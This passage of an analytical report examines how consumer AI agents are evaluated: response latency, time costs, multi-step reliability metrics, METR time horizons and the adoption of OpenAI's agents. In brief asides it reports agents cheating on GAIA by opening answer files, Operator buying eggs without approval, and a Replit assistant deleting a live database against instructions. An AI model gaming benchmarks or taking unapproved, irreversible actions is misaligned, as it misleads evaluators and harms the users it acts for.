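The usual gap between speakers in human conversation is about 0.2 seconds, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015), a review of research on recorded conversations. Preparing to speak takes more than 0.6 seconds, so people must predict the end of the other person's turn and plan a reply while still listening. The gap differs between languages and communities. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages that found an average gap of only 0.06 seconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half of the silences in conversations in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, lasted longer than 0.9 seconds. ChatGPT Voice, the fastest of the three phone apps, took about seven times the usual 0.2-second human gap to reply.

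Software designers usually rely on three more forgiving limits. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within 1 second leaves the user's train of thought intact, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. The limits trace back to a 1968 paper by Robert Miller, and the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen popularised them in the 1990s. Nielsen later argued on UX Tigers that such limits stay the same because the human brain doesn't change.

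There is less evidence for the exact limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds than you might expect from how well known they are. A contributor to Web Performance Calendar who doubted that there was much science behind them reviewed the research and found that writers on web performance cite Miller and Nielsen far more than anyone else. In a 2017 experiment described in the same publication, people using a mouse began to notice delays at between 0.034 and 0.137 seconds, with a mean of 0.065. Another contributor thought this supported the 0.1-second limit. It supports the order of magnitude, and *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats the 1-second and 10-second limits as approximate too.

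For spoken assistants, about 4 seconds seems to be a more useful limit. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues had people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The experience became worse beyond 4 seconds. Having the character say something like "Hmm, let's see" and make a thinking gesture helped, but a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. Because the study compared only three delays, the turning point could lie anywhere between 4 and 6.5 seconds.

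People are more patient when they type. Tan and colleagues gave 240 people a chatbot that began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and asked them to write or get advice with it. The delay did not change how they used it, and those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Some participants took a long wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. But the participants were recruited to finish a set task and did not have the option of using a phone instead. The result is good evidence that a slow answer to a hard question doesn't put people off at once, but poor evidence of how they would react to a delay when setting a timer.

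The AI Pin was slow on simple requests, where people have the least patience. It could take close to 10 seconds to report the weather, according to Gizmodo, and just as long to send a text. That is about 50 times the usual gap in conversation, more than double the 4 seconds at which spoken agents become annoying, and right at the limit for holding a user's attention. *Wait for It* (2026) cites research in which people searching the web tolerated far more delay on phones than on desktop computers, but only up to 7 to 10 seconds. The Pin's waits could also end in failure. David Pierce asked it to note down a library book sale and got an error message after 10 seconds, according to his review, which Boing Boing quoted.

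### Agents that operate a computer

Agents that click through websites and programs take minutes, while a spoken assistant takes seconds. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) ran two such agents on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a test of everyday computer jobs. An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds.

Calls to large models took almost all of the time. One agent, GTA1, spent 97% of its time planning its next action and judging between candidate plans, and about 1% taking screenshots and clicking. The agents also slowed down because they sent the model the history of all earlier steps each time, so later steps could take three times as long as early ones. When GTA1 tried to make Bing the default search engine, it planned the right click but repeatedly clicked the wrong part of the screen. One such loop lasted 27 minutes.

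Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out the fewest steps a person needs for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. After comparing these with the records of 16 agents, they concluded that the best agent took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They got this range by dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by two versions of an efficiency score, 15.6% and 9.6%. The score falls when successful runs take extra steps, but it also falls when the agent uses up its allowance of steps on tasks it fails. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks, always in the fewest possible steps, and uses half its allowance on the average failure. Its score would be 20%, so this method would give a factor of two even though the agent wasted no steps on its successes. The true excess on successful tasks is therefore smaller than the published range.

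Agents have improved since then, but they are still slow. Recent ones complete 79% to 83% of the original OSWorld tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on small tasks, each involving a single part of an interface. Gemini 3 Flash, working through the browser-control software Browser-Use, passed 95.2% of them but stayed within the human number of steps on only 56.1%, even though one of its steps could contain up to four actions. GPT-5 mini, working from plain screenshots, passed 48.9% and stayed within the human number on only 19.0%. Agents that used a page's underlying structure, or screenshots with a label on each control, typically matched the human step count. But even the fastest configuration took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. Counting only steps would miss most of this delay, so it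 is worth comparing both the agent's actions with the fewest a person needs and its time with a person's.

The share of an agent's time spent on the model varies a lot by task. *JS²* (2026) reports a range from 60% for one set of web-search tasks to 99.9% for a set of coding tasks. In half of the ten applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), other parts such as searches and databases took most of the time. *Skim* (2026) reports that web agents spend a median of 4.7 seconds per step on the model and 6.6 on the browser, so an infinitely fast model would shorten a step by only about 40%. A faster model may therefore fix a slow coding agent but not a slow agent that books restaurants.

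### Adding up the full time cost

The wait is only part of what an assistant costs its user. The full time cost of a task has four parts:

- *Instructing* is the time it takes to say or type the request, including any answers to the assistant's questions.
- *Attended waiting* is the part of the delay during which the user can't get on with something else.
- *Checking* is the time it takes to see whether the result is right.
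- *Repair* is the time it takes to put a failure right, multiplied by how often failures happen.

If a user goes back to the phone after each failure, the average repair time per task is the failure rate times the time the task takes by phone. In an invented example, sending a text message by phone takes 15 seconds. One assistant makes the user wait 10 seconds and fails one time in five, and another takes 2 seconds and fails one time in fifty.

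| Illustrative text message | Slow assistant | Fast assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Waiting | 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Checking | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repair | 1/5 × 15 = 3 seconds | 1/50 × 15 = 0.3 seconds |
| Total | 20 seconds | about 9 seconds |
| By phone | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

The slow assistant takes 5 seconds longer than the phone, and the fast one takes about 6 seconds less. Cutting only the slow assistant's failure rate to one in fifty would bring its time to just over 17 seconds, still longer than the phone's. Shortening only its wait would bring its time to 12 seconds. So in this example, shortening the wait saves more time than reducing failures.

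The break-even success rate that helps a maker decide on a release simplifies here to *a*/*b*, where *a* is the number of seconds one attempt with the assistant takes and *b* is the number the phone takes. For the fast assistant this is 9/15, or 60%. For the slow one it is 17/15, which is more than 100%, so it cannot break even. This assumes that the user notices each failure immediately. If not, the repair figure should include the time and trouble that follow.

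A tester has to measure the failure rate through repeated trials, but can get the other times from the recording used to measure the wait. Users' own estimates are a poor substitute for these measurements. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which people overestimated how much AI helped them with simple tasks. It also shows how much time instructing an assistant can take. Participants who copied and pasted text finished in about 66 seconds, and those who didn't took about 102 seconds, though some of the difference may be because quicker people paste more.

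Checking an assistant's output can use up most of the time it saves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote a short essay with an AI's suggestions took a median of 213 seconds, against 237 for those who wrote alone. They saved only about 10% because they spent so long judging the suggestions. Checking time is easy to overlook in a demonstration, where the presenter already knows the answer is right.

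### Tasks that run in the background

A long delay matters little if the user can do something else in the meantime. For a long task, the tester should therefore record the user's time separately from the machine's, as *NeuDiff Agent* (2026) does for an agent that processes data from crystal experiments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that comparing prices for a holiday takes 20 minutes by hand. With an agent, the user spends 2 minutes giving instructions, waits 25 minutes while it runs, and spends 5 minutes checking the result. One time in five, the user has to redo the job by hand, which adds 4 minutes on average. A user who watches the agent throughout spends 36 minutes, and one who makes dinner while it runs spends 11. Doubling the agent's speed would save the second user no time. But if checking took 15 minutes instead of 5, that user would spend 21 minutes, more than doing the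 job by hand.

For waits between these extremes, it is hard to say how much time to count against the agent. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports interviews about waits of 15 seconds to several minutes with 12 people at a large technology company who regularly use AI agents. The web agents in *Skim* take 30 to 120 seconds per task, within that range. The tester should watch what people do during the wait. If they stare at the screen, all of it counts. If they switch to something else, the only time that counts is what they need to notice that the agent has finished and get back into the task.

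Delay still matters for an agent working in the background when it stops to ask the user a question, as ChatGPT Agent did before a purchase. If the agent asks 5 minutes into a task and the user checks at 25 minutes, the agent has been idle for 20. Users also find out about failures later. Someone who sends a text message learns within seconds if it fails, but someone who left an agent to book a table may not find out until the restaurant is full.

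## How to measure reliability over tasks of many steps

An agent that books a table has to find the restaurant's page, choose the date, time and number of guests, enter a name and phone number, and confirm. A mistake at any of these points can ruin the booking. In the simplest model, a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, so the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time.

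| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An agent must get each step right about 99.5% of the time to finish a 20-step task nine times in ten. A reviewer who tests 20 single actions can easily mistake an agent that is right 95% of the time for one this good, because the 95% agent has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

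### Where the simple model fails

Steps are not independent, because mistakes cluster in tasks that are hard for the agent. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's tasks are on websites where 99.5% of its steps succeed, and the rest are on websites where only 54.5% do. It still averages 95% per step, but it finishes about 81% of its 20-step tasks instead of the 36% expected if steps were independent.

Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. ChatGPT Agent checked a new screenshot after each action. If an agent with 95% success per step repairs 80% of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and it finishes 82% of 20-step tasks. The best agents now complete day-long software jobs, which they could hardly do without repair. But repair doesn't help when the agent repeats the same mistake, as GTA1 did when it spent 27 minutes clicking the wrong part of the screen, or when the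 mistake is a message it has already sent.

Success rates don't always fall steadily as tasks get longer, as they would if every step carried the same risk of failure. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, covers the model's results on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, but about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. METR had few tasks that long, so chance may explain some of this difference.

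The simple model can also be too optimistic. If an agent logs in to the wrong account early on, every later step becomes harder. The success rate per step is therefore a poor guide to success on whole tasks, so testers should run the tasks from start to finish.

### Repeating the same task

Testers who run a task several times use two measures. *Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Pass@k matters to someone filming a launch video, who needs only one good take, while pass^k matters to someone who relies on the agent every morning. For one task with success rate *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. For a set of tasks, the tester calculates each measure task by task and then averages the results. Applying the formulas to the average success rate would give the wrong answer.

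Both agents succeed 70% of the time on average. The steady agent always succeeds at the same seven tasks in ten and always fails at the other three. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of success at every task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Pass@8 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| Pass^8 | 70% | 6% |

Running each task once can't distinguish these agents, but running each task twice usually can. The steady agent gives the same result both times, while the erratic agent gives different results on 42% of tasks. The chance that the erratic agent's two results match on every one of ten tasks is about 0.4%.

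Most people could live with the steady agent once they had learned which three tasks it fails, because they would do those themselves and give it the other seven. With the erratic agent, they would have to check everything. The erratic agent is still the better choice when failures are obvious and retrying is easy, as in searching for a photograph but not in booking a table, because at least one of three attempts succeeds 97% of the time. Being steady doesn't help on the tasks an agent fails. The shopper who asked Siri again for the items still to buy got the same incomplete list.

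Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third and sometimes succeeded at the rest. If it solved the last group half the time, its average was 50%, its pass@8 about 67% and its pass^8 about 33%. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 of 19 software tasks (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably. METR estimated that these tasks would take people more than eight hours. The 21% is closer to what a person could depend on.

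### The Princeton study of reliability

Users phrase the same request differently from day to day, websites change or break, and users need some idea of when to double-check the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tried to measure all of this. They borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers treat reliability as more than average performance, and split reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total.

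| Dimension | What the metrics cover | How the team measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost and time | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Success despite tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Success rate under the disturbance divided by the normal rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the two | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
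| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how much harm this did | Another language model read the record and judged it |

*Calibration* is high when an agent that claims 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is high when the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always claims 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help its user decide which answers to check.

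The first version of the study tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the final version tested 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. The team ran every task five times and had an older model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each request. It also injected faults such as failed logins and tool errors with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used.

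Reliability improved much less than accuracy. On the online leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The gap is real, but the way the score is calculated exaggerates it. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome because it failed nearly everything every time. Most agents also started near the maximum for coping with faults, so they had little room to improve. Comparing how far agents fall short of a perfect score is fairer. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the error rate fell by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

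#### Rewording, repetition and confidence

Rewording requests lowered success more than injecting faults into the tools did. Averaged over the leaderboard's 15 agents, success under injected faults was about 97% of the normal rate, and eight agents lost nothing. With reworded requests it was about 86%, and the worst agent lost nearly a quarter of its successes. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so some of the loss may come from details it dropped. Even so, the result is worrying for consumer products, because customers can't be expected to find the wording that works. Reviewers can easily test for this problem, since they can reword a request in seconds but can't easily make an airline's website fail.

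The team scores consistency of outcome as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The leaderboard's averages run from 0.55 to 0.87. With only five runs, the score overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because some tasks would have lopsided results by chance.

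An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, as Princeton explains. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper* used that version and reported scores of 30% to 75%, which were therefore the shares of tasks on which all five runs agreed. These shares are easier to interpret than the corrected scores. They mean that the outcome varied across runs on 25% to 70% of the tasks.

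The agents were also poor at judging their own work. Their discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence gave its user almost no help in deciding which results to check. Calibration has improved in recent models.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. The agents they tested tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. The agents also used varying amounts of time and computing on identical tasks, with a typical spread of roughly 20% to 40% of the average, so users would wait longer for the same errand on some runs than on others.

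#### Newer models and the limits of the study

The team has since added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models to its results. All were clearly more accurate than their predecessors. They were slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. By late 2026 there were stronger models, which the results do not cover. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. This suggests that the newest models still fall short of dependable work, but it does not measure how much their results vary between runs.

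Several limits make the Princeton results a rough guide to consumer products:

- The team tested two benchmarks, and on τ-bench a single task is worth almost 4 percentage points.
- It ran each benchmark with a single *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. A finished product has its own scaffold, which may catch errors that this one missed.
- It set the models' randomness to zero where it could. The agents that people use may vary more.
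- A language model judged the harm, and it may make mistakes of its own.

The team also found that its agents could cheat on GAIA. Some could open a file containing the answers, and others went to websites that hosted them. The team closed these loopholes for the final version, but they show how a benchmark score can rise without any gain in ability.

A more basic objection is that reliability will take care of itself once agents are accurate enough, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that high-stakes work without human supervision would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that extending their trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability within three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to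 be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. There is little evidence for either forecast. But most consumer errands are not high-stakes, so the accuracy they require is much lower.

### Severity and the price of eggs

A success rate counts every failure equally. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43 without his approval. A success rate would count this the same as reporting the wrong price, which would have wasted only a little of his time.

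Rabanser and colleagues cite the purchase as a case in which an agent bypassed the user's confirmation. One incident shows that the safeguard could fail, but not how often it did. To show that unapproved purchases happen less than once in a thousand, a maker would need about 3,000 purchases, all of them approved.

The average cost of such errors can be deceptively small. If an agent wasted $31.43 on one shopping errand in a hundred, the loss would average about 31 cents per errand, which many people would pay to avoid shopping. But the user could not know which errand would go wrong, so they would have to watch them all. As in the holiday example, watching an agent can take longer than doing the job by hand.

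To score safety, the Princeton team multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by the average harm when it does, and subtracts the result from 1. Low harm counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks and an agent that does serious harm in 1% therefore both score 0.99, though few users would find them equally acceptable. The weights also make the worst harm only four times as bad as the mildest, yet the same paper mentions a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against instructions. The team avoids part of this problem by reporting frequency and harm separately and leaving safety out of its overall score.

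Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on τ-bench, though the latest models broke rules much less often than older ones. A tester of a consumer agent should keep a separate list of every payment, message, booking or deletion that the user did not approve, with its cost and whether the user could undo it. The tester should also check what enforces the approval step. A model that has learned to ask permission will ask most of the time, but payment software that holds the money until the user presses a button limits the damage even when the model does not ask.

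### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of what agents can do over long tasks is METR's *time horizon*. An agent's 50% horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. By this measure, booking a table is a very short task.

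A 50% horizon of 27 hours does not mean that agents are dependable on every shorter task. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length, and the same curve gives a much shorter 80% horizon. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, whereas it would be about a third under the simple model of independent steps.

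METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures gives about 9 minutes at 90% success and about 30 seconds at 99%. If the curve kept its shape as the horizon grew to 27 hours, the best public models would now have horizons of roughly 5 hours at 80% and 6 minutes at 99%.

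These extrapolations are shaky, especially for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises smoothly with length. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes many consumer errands. So an agent that succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks may do little better on two-minute ones, and delegating shorter tasks would not be much safer.

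The 50% figures are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that noise in those times probably makes the 80% horizons look too short and the 50% horizons of the most capable models too long. The true gap may therefore be narrower than GPT-5's figures suggest.

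#### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. According to the METR page on time horizons, agents did worse on messier tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planning a holiday is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug, because no program can check whether the plan is good.

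Evidence from inside AI companies also points to shorter horizons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, an article on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. An average over all three kinds of work would have hidden this spread, much as an average can hide the difference between a steady agent and an erratic one. A researcher at OpenAI can learn to delegate the checks, where the agents are more reliable.

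*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such internal data contradict METR's trend. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is almost certainly too high, since METR's measurements in November reached 27 hours only at 50% success. If the 80% horizon were about 5 hours, it would be about 25 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's other comparison, of the same models, gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam is right that agents are much less dependable in everyday research than on METR's tasks, but the largest ratios overstate the difference.

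### What a consumer product would need

Most consumer errands take a person between a few seconds and half an hour, so the useful figure for a consumer product is its success rate on short errands, including those with ambiguous requests and badly designed websites. How high that rate must be depends on how often people use the product and how serious a failure is for them. Someone who makes five requests a day will see about one failure a week at a 97% success rate and one a month at 99.3%. If every errand had 20 independent steps and the agent never corrected its mistakes, it would need a success rate of about 99.97% per step to fail only once a month.

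Those rates are for an agent working without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. A person using an assistant sees the draft or search result before it has any effect. A maker can therefore release an agent that fills in a booking form on its own but leaves the user to submit it.

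A reviewer can check much of this in a couple of weeks by running ten of their own errands five times each, on different days so that one overloaded server doesn't spoil all five runs. The reviewer should reword the request each time, interrupt the connection during one run of each errand, and ask the agent how confident it is before looking at the result. The number of errands that succeed all five times gives pass^5, and the number that succeed at least once gives pass@5.

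Even 50 successes in a row would show only that the failure rate on errands like these is below about 6%, which could still mean a failure every three or four days for someone who makes five requests a day. Showing that the same person would see no more than one failure a month would take about 450 successes in a row. Few reviewers have time for that, but a maker with a test team does, and can publish the results.

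## How to test whether people have a use for a general agent

A fast and reliable agent can still go unused because its owner has no task for it. A product has a clear *purpose* for a person if it does some recurring task better than the baseline, counting the person's own time, and the person thinks of the product when the task comes up.

Makers offer general agents for any job that someone can do on a computer. These agents have the most trouble with the second condition because, like the R1 at launch, they accept any request without suggesting one. Makers try to solve this by showing sample tasks, which often fail the first condition. Buying the ingredients for a dinner party makes a good demonstration, but few people give dinner parties often enough to form a habit of asking an agent for help.

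### What happened to ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the start of 2025 that he expected agents to join the workforce that year. ChatGPT Agent, released that July, was the company's main attempt to give one to ordinary subscribers. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the effort, reported that four million paying subscribers used it in its peak week, around the launch. That was about 11% of the 35 million people who then used a paid plan each week. A few months later, fewer than one million used it weekly, less than 3% of the same 35 million. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

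The product missed an internal goal of reaching 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users. ChatGPT had 680 million weekly users at the time, so the goal would have required 68 million people, nearly twice the number of subscribers, and only subscribers could use the agent. Either OpenAI planned to open the agent to everyone, or the goal referred to paying users, in which case the product met it during the launch period and then fell below it. The drop from four million users to one million is therefore better evidence of failure than the missed goal.

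The same person said that people "didn't quite know what to do" with a general agent that used a browser. The Information connected this with a wider problem, that many people don't realise an ordinary chatbot can, for example, look at a photograph of a dying plant and suggest how to save it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some subscribers did not know the agent existed, and that problems with speed, reliability and security also hurt usage. It also blames the name, since ChatGPT could already browse and write code without the "Agent" label. Both articles got their usage figures from the same anonymous person, so the second article does not confirm the first one's figures.

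The venture-capital firm a16z (2025) found the agent "somewhat slow and buggy" in its own trials, which gives some independent support to the complaints about quality. The danger of hidden instructions, which Willison suspected had also delayed Siri, limited the product as well. OpenAI told people to watch the agent and to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", and on certain sites the agent worked only while its user supervised. The advice was sensible, but it ruled out the kind of job people would most like to hand over.

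Usage limits made it harder to form a habit. Subscribers on the $20 Plus plan got 40 requests a month, and each run of a scheduled task counted as one, so a single daily task would have used about 30. But the cap can't explain the fall in weekly users, because one request a week was enough to count as a weekly user.

### Never knew what to ask, or tried it and left

Usage can be low because people never had a task for the agent or because they gave it one and were disappointed. These problems need different fixes, and a maker who confuses them may spend a year speeding up a product that most people have no use for. The maker can usually tell them apart using its logs and a short survey of people who don't appear in the logs.

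| What happened | What the data would show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The person did not know the agent existed | No requests; in a survey, the person doesn't recognise the name | Putting it where people already work |
| The person knew of it but had no task | Opened it and typed nothing, or only copied one of the maker's examples | A narrower product, or suggestions based on the person's own work |
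| The task was a rare one | The first request succeeded, and no second followed for weeks | Little, unless the agent can do something more frequent |
| The agent disappointed | The first request failed, or the person gave up part-way and finished by hand | More speed and reliability |
| The person found the baseline easier | Several successes, then a return to the phone or browser for the same task | Less instructing and checking |

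A person's first request is especially informative. If most people copy theirs from a sample on the launch page, they are testing the product and have not yet found a use for it.

The published figures on ChatGPT Agent give only part of the answer. In its best week, 31 million of the 35 million paying users did not use it. They either had not heard of it or had nothing to ask, so the insider's explanation fits them well. It is harder to explain why three million or more people used it at the peak and later stopped. They had found something to ask at least once, and may have left because they were disappointed or had no second task.

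A few people did have a use for the agent. When OpenAI withdrew it in 2026, subscribers complained on the company's forum, in a thread called *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*. One had been giving the agent a test account's username and password so it could try out a website under development. Others wanted the secure handover at the login page and found that the replacement, ChatGPT Work, did not offer it. These people had recurring tasks and no good substitute. Their complaints don't show how many such people there were, but OpenAI could have learned a good deal about the product's purpose by asking them how they used it.

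### Why Codex and ChatGPT Work did better

Use of OpenAI's later agents has grown. In July 2026 the company said that more than 10 million people a week were using either Codex, its coding agent, or ChatGPT Work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) cautions that this is the company's own estimate and doesn't show how many of those people pay for the agents or will keep using them.

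Most of the 10 million were Codex users. Codex passed 5 million weekly users at the end of May and 6 million on 12 July, and had reached roughly 8 million a few days later. If it still had 8 million when the combined total passed 10 million, only about 2 million people were using Work without Codex. Work was less than two weeks old, so many of them were presumably trying it for the first time, just as four million subscribers had once tried ChatGPT Agent.

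The 10 million also looks smaller as a share of ChatGPT's users. Four million was about 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025, and 10 million is about 0.8% of the 1.2 billion that Altman announced in September 2026. The new agents were also open to more people, because the desktop app offered both on every plan, including the free one. So the failure and the success differ mostly in whether use fell or grew. ChatGPT Agent lost users within months of its launch, whereas Codex had grown more than sixfold in the four months after its desktop app came out in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

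*Clearer purpose* is one possible explanation. Software developers have work for Codex every day and can tell at once which tasks to give it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI drew this lesson from ChatGPT Agent and turned to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. But at the end of 2025, a16z counted Shopping Research among the new ChatGPT features that had not broken through in usage or retention. This is weak evidence that a clear label is not enough, because Shopping Research was then very new and a16z is an investor with opinions about where start-ups can beat OpenAI. ChatGPT Work is also about as general as ChatGPT Agent was, although OpenAI now advises new users to start with "a task you already know well", such as a monthly budget report. That is good advice because such a task recurs and the user can spot mistakes in the result.

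*Better models* are another. Use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released GPT-5.6, the model that runs Work. But OpenAI launched Work on the same day, and Altman had repeatedly reset people's usage limits to encourage adoption, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the model contributed. Better models seem to have had less effect on use of the chatbot. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati report in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that big upgrades used to bring a surge in usage, but that over the following year some staff noticed people responding differently. For requests like recipes, the old model's answers may already have been good enough.

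The remaining explanation is *different users*. In June 2026 only about 20% of Codex's users, or about a million people, were knowledge workers rather than developers. Roughly as many people still used ChatGPT Agent after its collapse. By that comparison, OpenAI had not yet found many more uses for an agent outside software than it had in 2025, though the number of knowledge workers using Codex was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

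Adoption inside OpenAI followed the same order. OpenAI reports that its average engineer had moved most of their use of the company's products to Codex by December 2025, while its lawyers, recruiters and finance staff did so only around April 2026. It measured use in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model produces. An agent produces far more text per job than a chatbot does per question, so an engineer with 99% of their tokens in Codex may still ask ChatGPT many questions a day. OpenAI's employees also have unusual reasons to use its products.

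Whether an agent has a purpose depends on who is using it. Developers have a task that meets all three conditions, and they can often check the result by running it. Better models were surely necessary too, since the agents of mid-2025 could not have done the long tasks that people now give Codex. But a better model helps most where people already have a use for it, which best explains why the growth began with developers and spread to others.

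OpenAI could test this by counting how many of the three million people who stopped using ChatGPT Agent now use Work every week. If most do, the old product was probably just not good enough. If few do, the new users are different people with different tasks.

Heavy use can be a sign that people have tasks for an agent. Soon after ChatGPT Work launched, users complained that they were running out of their allowance quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. This was partly because each long task used a lot of the allowance, but users who reached the limit must also have had tasks to give the agent.

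### What people ask chatbots for

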